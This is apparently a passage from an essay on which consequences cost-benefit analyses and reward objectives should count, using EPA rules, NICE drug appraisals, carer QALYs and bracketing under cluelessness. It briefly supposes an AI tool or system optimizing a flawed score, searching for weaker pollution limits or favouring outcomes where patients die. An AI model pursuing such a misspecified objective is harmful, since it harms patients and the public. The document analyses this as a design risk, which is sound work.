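For larger rules, leaving out a consequence can reverse the result of a cost-benefit analysis. In September 2026, EPA repealed its limits on greenhouse gases from power plants. Those limits had also reduced other pollution. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the health benefits lost through the repeal are worth more than twice the savings EPA expects.

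### What a drafting tool would copy

Suppose an official asks a language model to draft the analysis of a new air-pollution rule and supplies EPA's recent analyses as examples. The model will probably follow their layout, with costs in dollars, emissions in tons and health effects in a paragraph. Its summary will then give the net cost, because it can add together only the dollar figures.

Economists normally price a lower risk of death by what people would pay for it. In an example from Resources for the Future, people would pay $10 each on average to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000. Preventing one expected death among 100,000 people is then worth $1 million. If an invented rule costs companies $4 million and prevents ten deaths, the two ways of counting give

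With health priced: (10 × $1 million) − $4 million = $6 million gained

Without it: $4 million lost

An effect without a price counts as zero in a sum of dollars. A careful reader of the full document might still give the ten deaths some weight, but a tool that ranks options by net cost would ignore them and rank having no rule above any rule that costs companies money. If the official asked the tool to improve the result, it would search for cheaper, weaker limits.

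Whether a model copies the narrower count depends on its source material. Its training text probably also contains many older EPA analyses that priced health benefits, so without recent examples it might include those benefits, perhaps at outdated values. In health care, a model that followed NICE's manual would report £20,000 per QALY for drug A, and one that followed the Dutch rules would report £30,667. An official who saw only the answer could not tell which rules the model had followed.

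### Do the proposed safeguards cover scope?

Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, offer policymakers five principles, whose initials spell the name:

- Control: people decide what the model is for and remain able to do the work without it.
- Rigour: they check its output against original sources and with experts.
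- Accountability: a named person answers for each decision to which the model contributed.
- Fairness: they find out which groups, ideas and perspectives the model under-represents, and look for them elsewhere.
- Transparency: they disclose where and how they used the model.

None of the five covers which consequences an analysis should count. An official could follow nearly all of them and still publish an analysis that lists the invented rule as a $4 million loss. The cost figure would match its source, a named person would be responsible for the document, and it would include a note that a model had drafted it.

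The principle of rigour might help if one of the experts happened to ask about health. Fairness comes closest to covering this case, because Fourie and colleagues also warn that what is missing from a model's training text will largely be missing from its output. An official who read that principle broadly might ask whether the analysis had left out people living downwind of a power plant. But the principle is about gaps that come from the model, and in the turbine analysis EPA itself had removed the value of those people's health.

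As a safeguard, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán propose giving models real spending figures. This would probably raise the share for pensions, but it would also make existing budgets the standard for new ones. Fulay and colleagues want designers to tell people when a system is acting on its own estimate of their interests. Barnett and colleagues recommend consulting a representative sample of the people affected and having experts rule out unworkable measures first. They also suggest that future versions could try to limit the harm to whoever is worst off, which would change the objective.

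## Ways of choosing and testing a boundary

An official who follows all of those safeguards still has to decide which consequences to count, and so does anyone who designs a reward. Philosophers and economists have defended four principles: count everything anyone can foresee, count only what the decision-maker is responsible for, count costs and benefits in matched pairs, or refuse to treat some consequences as reasons, however large they are. The principles conflict, and drug A passes under some and fails under others.

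### Count everything anyone can foresee

When treatment frees a worker from addiction, the worker's health improves and the employer loses fewer days of work. Brock (2003), in *Separate spheres and indirect benefits*, argues that the employer's gain and any losses to other people are as real as the worker's gain. Someone who leaves out some of these consequences will sometimes choose the option that does less good overall.

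The main objection, from Culyer, is that there is no obvious place to stop counting consequences. Brock warns that the further an analysis extends, the less reliable its estimates become and the more room they leave for prejudice. For example, if analysts undervalue unpaid work at home, they will underestimate the wider benefits of treating the women who do most of it. Searching over many options makes the problem worse, because the search tends to pick options whose uncertain benefits are overestimated.

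Persad and du Toit (2019), in *The Case for Valuing Non-Health and Indirect Benefits*, reply that an easy measurement is useless if it measures the wrong thing. Polling a classroom is far easier than holding a national vote, but the poll doesn't show what the country wants. This argument is a good reason to estimate a survivor's medical costs, for which records exist, but it helps less with consequences that nobody knows how to estimate.

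### Count only what the decision-maker is responsible for

Governments divide their work between departments. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, whom Brock quotes, describes a health minister who spends her budget on health and says of everything else, "that's not my department". This arrangement lets people work on what they understand and makes it clear who answers for the result. It can also take wider benefits into account, since the agriculture department can add its own money to research on a disease if that research would also help farmers.

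Which consequences someone should count depends on their job. Brock thinks legislators choosing between hospitals and roads should consider how both affect the economy, because they are responsible for the economy. He thinks a doctor choosing between two patients should not consider economic effects, partly because seriously ill people need to trust that their doctor cares only about their medical needs.

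But departments that each ignore the others' concerns can undo one another's work. Persad and du Toit imagine a health ministry that introduces a foreign insect-eating animal to reduce malaria, although the damage to wildlife outweighs the gain in health. The environment ministry then pays to exterminate the animal, ignoring the malaria deaths that follow. If the release costs £2 million and the extermination £5 million, the country has spent £7 million to end up roughly where it began. Persad and du Toit conclude that departments should propose different means to the same overall goal.

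### Count costs and benefits in matched pairs

Nyman's rule, which ties each cost to the benefit it produces, can be extended beyond medical care. Persad and du Toit compare two ways of controlling an infectious disease. Spraying pesticide costs $10,000 per QALY. Spraying and also restoring the land costs $12,000 per QALY, but it produces $4,000 in farming benefits per QALY. If an analysis counts the cost of restoring the land but not the better harvests, spraying alone looks better. Counting both lowers the net cost of the combined programme to $8,000 per QALY, which makes it the better choice.

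People can apply this principle without agreeing on how far the analysis should reach, because it only requires them to include both sides of a consequence or neither. For the same reason, it can fail to settle a decision. Drug A costs £30,667 per QALY with the costs and benefits of unrelated care included and £50,000 with both left out. Both figures satisfy the principle, but at a threshold of £35,000 the drug passes on the first and fails on the second.

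Analysts who add missing benefits can also count the same benefit twice. Persad and du Toit give the example of the disability-adjusted life year, a measure of the harm done by disease. Early versions gave extra weight to the middle years of life, partly because children and old people depend on adults of that age. An analyst who used those weights and then added the value of the adults' work would have counted some of that value twice.

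### Refuse to count some consequences, whatever their size

In 1962, a Seattle hospital could give dialysis to only 17 patients, while about 10,000 Americans died of kidney failure each year. A committee that became known as the "God Committee" chose among the medically suitable candidates, favouring parents, the educated, the employed and people who seemed able to help others. *Are Indirect Benefits Relevant to Health Care Allocation Decisions?* (Du Toit and Millum, 2016) contrasts the committee with the network that now allocates donated organs in the United States, which considers only patients' medical condition, waiting time and distance from the organ.

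The case against the committee's method is that it is unfair. Suppose two groups have the same illness, but one group works and the other has retired. Brock argues that equal medical need gives both groups an equal claim to treatment. The employers' gain is a reason to treat the workers, but nobody owes the workers that gain, so it does not strengthen their claim. If there isn't enough medicine for everyone, a lottery would be fairer.

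The philosopher Frances Kamm adds that choosing the workers would treat the retired patients merely as means, because they would lose their chance of treatment only for being less useful to others. But Kamm does allow some benefits to a third person to count. Suppose one dose can save either Ann or Ben, and Ben runs fast enough to take a share of it to Carl, who has the same disease. Kamm thinks it is fair to choose Ben, because Carl needs the drug itself. If Ben were instead a surgeon who would later operate on Carl, choosing him for that reason would be unfair, because Carl would need Ben rather than the drug.

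Brock is stricter about the runner. He thinks Ann should still get some chance, but he accepts that a large enough benefit to others could justify an unfair choice. He also considers giving indirect benefits some weight, but less than direct ones, and finds no principled way to decide how much less.

Du Toit and Millum reject the distinction between direct and indirect benefits. They argue that what a resource is for depends on how someone describes it. A cancer drug, for example, may exist to shrink tumours, to prolong life or to make money. They also describe a case in which one treatment can save either of two adults, one of whom has a sick child who will die without that parent's care. The child has as much at stake as the patients, but if only direct benefits count, the child's life has no influence on the decision.

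The other adult might complain about losing to a parent and child together. To test whether this complaint depends on indirectness, du Toit and Millum change the case so that the parent and the child each need half a dose of the same drug. Both benefits are now direct, but the other adult's complaint is just as strong, so indirectness can't be what makes the choice seem unfair. Du Toit and Millum suggest that in the case of the workers, people are really objecting to something else, such as further disadvantaging people who are already badly off, or letting a tiny gain for each of many people outweigh one person's treatment.

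This comparison is hard to answer, and it applies to families more widely. *Cost-effectiveness, pharmaceutical pricing and the value flower* (2026) asks why anyone who wants to improve people's health should care whether an improvement reaches a patient or a relative. The comparison doesn't rule out all prohibitions, since many people would give no weight to a sadist's pleasure in someone's suffering, whether that pleasure was a direct or an indirect effect. A prohibition needs a reason that concerns the consequence itself. Path-specific objectives let designers impose a prohibition on an AI system, but they don't supply the reason.

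### May a patient's later costs count against treating them?

Most of this debate concerns benefits, but Lippert-Rasmussen and Lauridsen (2010), in *Justice and the allocation of healthcare resources*, hold that indirect costs are relevant for the same reason. Suppose that the NHS has one course of drug A left and two patients who would each gain 1.5 QALYs. One will need £8,000 a year of other care and the second, who is on dialysis, £30,000. Over two years, treating the first patient saves

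2 × (£30,000 − £8,000) = £44,000

At £35,000 per QALY, that money would produce 1.26 QALYs for other people. On Brock's view of fairness, the two patients have equal claims, and the saving does not strengthen the first patient's claim. On du Toit and Millum's view, the people who would gain the 1.26 QALYs are like the child in their example, because ignoring the saving would leave them out entirely.

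Kamm's runner suggests a way to separate medical costs from other costs. Dialysis draws on the budget that other patients need directly, so counting its cost helps to share out that budget. A pension or a lost tax payment has no such connection with anybody's treatment. Under this distinction, a health service could count later medical costs but not pensions, which is close to the Dutch rule.

The dialysis patient is also already worse off, which is the best reason not to base the decision on cost alone. A health service can allow for this by setting a higher threshold, as de Vries and colleagues suggest, and still count the cost. A national body comparing programmes can reasonably count such costs, but a doctor with two patients in the waiting room should not.

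### Consequences that nobody can estimate

In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued that people have almost no idea what their actions will eventually lead to. If the rightness of an action depends on all its consequences, people can hardly ever know whether they are acting rightly. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

Greaves (2016) argues in *Cluelessness* that one form of cluelessness is harmless. Helping an old woman across the road might lead to the birth of a dictator two centuries later, but so might not helping her, and no evidence favours either possibility. The two cancel out, leaving only the benefit to the woman to consider. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes the distinction this argument depends on and presents the problem as worse than Greaves allows.

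The harder form arises when there are real but conflicting reasons to expect large effects. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, use the example of a donor who can pay for mosquito nets, which save children from malaria, or grant a wish to a sick child. Saving lives increases the population, which might speed up progress or use up resources. In their illustration, the nets are worth 10 to the child they save and the wish is worth 1 to the child who receives it. The future is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The probability that they run out is 0.3 after a wish, but could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8 after buying nets:

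Wish: 1 + (0.3 × −100) + (0.7 × 50) = 6

Nets, if the probability is 0.3: 10 + (0.3 × −100) + (0.7 × 50) = 15

Nets, if the probability is 0.8: 10 + (0.8 × −100) + (0.2 × 50) = −60

The donor can't say which is better. Kollin and colleagues propose to "bracket" the future, setting aside the people for whom the donor is clueless about which option is better. That leaves a comparison of 10 against 1, so the donor buys the nets.

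They note that this favours helping people now over trying to improve the distant future. Unlike discounting, it depends on how little somebody knows about an effect rather than when it occurs.

Bracketing could give analysts a reason to stop counting before they reach the survivor's grandchildren, whose net effect on everybody else is unknown. It does not justify leaving out drug A's £8,000 a year, because analysts can estimate that cost from records.

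### How setting people aside can go wrong

The simplest version, bottom-up bracketing, examines each person separately and removes everyone for whom the comparison is unclear. Kollin and colleagues show that it can choose an option that is certain to do less good. In the table, the first figure in each pair applies if some event happens and the second if it doesn't, and nobody has any idea how likely the event is:

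| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 1 | 10 or 0 | 0 or 10 | 11 |
| Option Y | 0 | 0 or 20 | 20 or 0 | 20 |

Option Y might be better or worse than option X for person 2, and likewise for person 3. Bottom-up bracketing therefore ignores them both and chooses X because it is better for person 1, although Y is better overall by 9 whatever happens. A health service could make the same mistake by buying an expensive drug for the patient who asks for it, when one of the other patients would gain more from the money but nobody can tell which.

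Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, which uses the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. Here the comparison is clear for all three people together, so top-down bracketing favors Y. Bottom-up bracketing still has defenders. *Results*, which announced the winners of a 2026 essay competition on cluelessness, praises a paper that supports choosing whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody.

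The answer top-down bracketing gives depends on how the work is divided. Suppose we add a fourth person, who gets 1 from X and nothing from Y, and one office looks after persons 1 and 2 while another looks after persons 3 and 4. In each office, the comparison is clear only for the person who gets 1, so both choose X, for a total of 12. A single office responsible for all four would choose Y, for a total of 20. Bracketing therefore works badly when each department has narrow responsibilities.

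Both versions can also go round in a circle:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option J | 2 | 2 or 10 |
| Option K | 1 | 20 or 2 |
| Option L | 0 | 10 or 20 |

Between J and K, person 2's result is unclear, so only person 1's result counts and J wins. K beats L for the same reason. But L is clearly better than J for person 2, who gains more than person 1 loses, so L beats J.

Somebody could exploit this. Suppose an agent that holds J knows it will get a chance to swap J for K and then, if it refuses, for L. It expects to take K, because otherwise it would go on to swap J for L. It ranks even a slightly worse version of J above K, so it will accept that worse version at the start, although it could have kept J by refusing both swaps. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first ruling out any plan that is clearly worse for everyone taken together, and bracketing only among the plans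 that remain. They are not sure this is the best solution, particularly when an agent could gather more information before choosing.

### Recompute the decision under several boundaries

Since no principle settles every case, a designer can at least find out how much depends on the choice. The most direct check is to repeat the calculation with different boundaries and report where the recommendation changes. For drug A, at the two ends of NICE's normal range, the results are:

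| Treatment of unrelated care | Cost per QALY | Threshold of £25,000 | Threshold of £35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits counted, costs left out | £20,000 | Accept | Accept |
| Both counted | £30,667 | Reject | Accept |
| Both left out | £50,000 | Reject | Reject |

A committee that counts the benefits of unrelated care can accept drug A at £35,000 without deciding whether to count the costs of that care, but at £25,000 its answer depends on that decision. NICE's paired analyses for patients with expensive care are a limited version of this check.

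The recommendation may also change for only some people. *Does productivity influence priority setting?* (2008) compared the health service's and society's perspectives on preventing heart disease. Both gave priority to roughly the same groups, but the health service's perspective excluded young working men and society's excluded old women. A single average for all patients would have hidden this difference.

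Agreement between several boundaries is reassuring only if they have different faults, and all three boundaries in the table leave out the patient's family. With a learning system, the designer also has to retrain the policy under the new objective, not just rescore the finished one. In the traffic simulator, measuring journey times would have revealed that the cars waiting on the ramp were a problem, but only retraining could have shown what the program would do under a better objective.

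### Find the switching value

A switching value is the size at which an uncertain or omitted quantity changes the recommendation. Let c be the yearly cost of unrelated care. Drug A reaches the £35,000 threshold when

(£30,000 + 2c) ÷ 1.5 = £35,000, so c = £11,250

An analyst who has no good estimate of the cost now only has to judge whether it could be more than £11,250 a year. If the average is £8,000, the cost probably doesn't exceed £11,250 for most patients, but it certainly does for those on dialysis. At a threshold of £25,000, the switching value is only £3,750, and drug A fails for almost anyone who needs much care.

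The method also works for quantities other than money. When £8,000 a year of care is included, drug A needs to produce at least £46,000 ÷ £35,000 = 1.31 QALYs. It would fall short of this if looking after the patient reduced a relative's health by more than about 0.09 QALYs in each of the two years.

Testing one quantity at a time can miss errors that matter only in combination. If care costs £10,000 a year instead of £8,000, drug A costs £33,333 per QALY and passes. If the patient gains 1.4 QALYs instead of 1.5, the drug costs £32,857 per QALY and passes. If both are true, the drug costs £50,000 ÷ 1.4 = £35,714 per QALY and fails. Analysts also can't calculate a switching value for a consequence they haven't thought of.

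### Ask whether the score would improve if the beneficiary died

Suppose that drug A's patient dies as soon as the health service has paid for the drug. The score loses the value of 1.5 QALYs, if it counts them, and gains whatever the patient's later life would have cost:

| What the score counts | Value of QALYs lost | Costs avoided | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury's accounts, with a £12,000 pension | Not counted | £40,000 | +£40,000 |
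| QALYs, without unrelated costs | £52,500 | £0 | −£52,500 |
| QALYs and all medical costs | £52,500 | £16,000 | −£36,500 |
| The same, for a patient who needs £30,000 a year | £52,500 | £60,000 | +£7,500 |

The check exposes the treasury's one-sided count. It also flags the last row, where the count includes both sides of every medical cost. A health service can use such a score because the service only decides which treatments to offer, and laws and doctors prevent it from doing anything worse. Nobody should give the same score to an AI system that has other ways to affect whether patients live.

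Real assessments have come close to failing this check when they counted carers. The usual method deducts from a carer's quality of life for every year the patient lives in poor health and stops when the patient dies, so longer survival reduces carers' QALYs. Mott, Schirrmacher, Al-Janabi and colleagues (2023) call this the "carer QALY trap" in *Modelling spillover effects on informal carers*. Healthcare Economist (2023) reports that in two NICE appraisals, counting carers reduced the QALYs gained from a new treatment and contributed to the finding that it was not cost-effective.

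Pennington, Davis and Cranmer (2025), in *Caring for and Caring about in Economic Evaluation*, show how much depends on the method. They recalculated the effects of a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that weakens children's muscles. The patient gained 10.9 QALYs. The effect on one carer was:

| What the analysis counts for the carer | QALYs |
|---|---|
| Only the harm from the patient's illness and care | −0.4 |
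| The carer's whole quality of life, but only while the patient is alive | +13.1 |
| The effect of providing care, plus the benefit of having a loved one alive and well | +1.5 |

The middle method attributes a larger health gain to the carer than to the patient, because it values the carer's life at zero once the patient has died. The last row shows the paper's own method, which uses survey evidence that carers' quality of life rises by about 0.12 for each full point of improvement in the patient's. For a year in which the child can sit unaided, the usual method deducts 0.03 QALYs for the carer, while the paper's method adds about 0.09.

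The total for this treatment is positive even with the usual method, because the patient gains so much. But in the same data, a year on a ventilator has a quality weight of 0.19, and each carer loses 0.08. The year therefore adds 0.11 QALYs if the patient has one carer but subtracts 0.05 if the patient has three, in which case the score would improve if the patient died.

Adding the harm of bereavement does not solve the problem. *How Does Bereavement Affect the Health-Related Quality of Life of Household Members* (2024) found that the harm is brief, and because every patient eventually dies, a treatment only postpones it. The usual method, making deductions, remains common. According to *Approaches used to model patient and carer health-related quality of life* (2026), NICE's assessments quantified carers' health for about a quarter of 111 uses of rare-disease treatments, mostly by this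 method.

The check can't show how to respond to an alarm. The strain on carers is real, and leaving it out would hide a reason to give them more help. *Caring for Carers* (2019) discusses whether a health service could justify refusing to treat someone because treatment would burden the family. Under the fourth principle, which seems right here, a service can count the strain when it decides how to support carers but refuse to count their relief at a patient's death as a reason against treatment.

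A score can also pass this check and still be wrong. NICE's usual count passes easily, because leaving out the costs of survival makes survival look better than it is. The check also doesn't detect costs that arise without any change in survival. Kearns mentions treatments that do not lengthen life but let patients have other treatments later, as when a drug makes someone fit enough for surgery.

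### List the costs that have no matching benefit

The last check needs no estimates. The designer writes down each consequence that enters the objective as a cost and looks for the entry that records what the cost produces. In the treasury's accounts for drug A, every benefit is missing:

| Consequence | Cost entry | Missing benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | £30,000 | 0.6 QALYs |
| Unrelated care | £16,000 | 0.9 QALYs |
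| Pension | £24,000 paid | £24,000 received |

The designer should also list benefits that have no matching cost, which under NICE's exclusion would include the 0.9 QALYs. The same exercise works for a reward, where the penalty for the survivors in the cancer-cure example would have no matching benefit.

A complete set of pairs can still contain the wrong amounts or omit a consequence from both lists. For example, Drug A's patient may enjoy the two years in ways that no health questionnaire measures, and a daughter may give up her job to help. Some costs should remain unpaired, such as the repair bill after a drug makes a driver drowsy and causes a crash.
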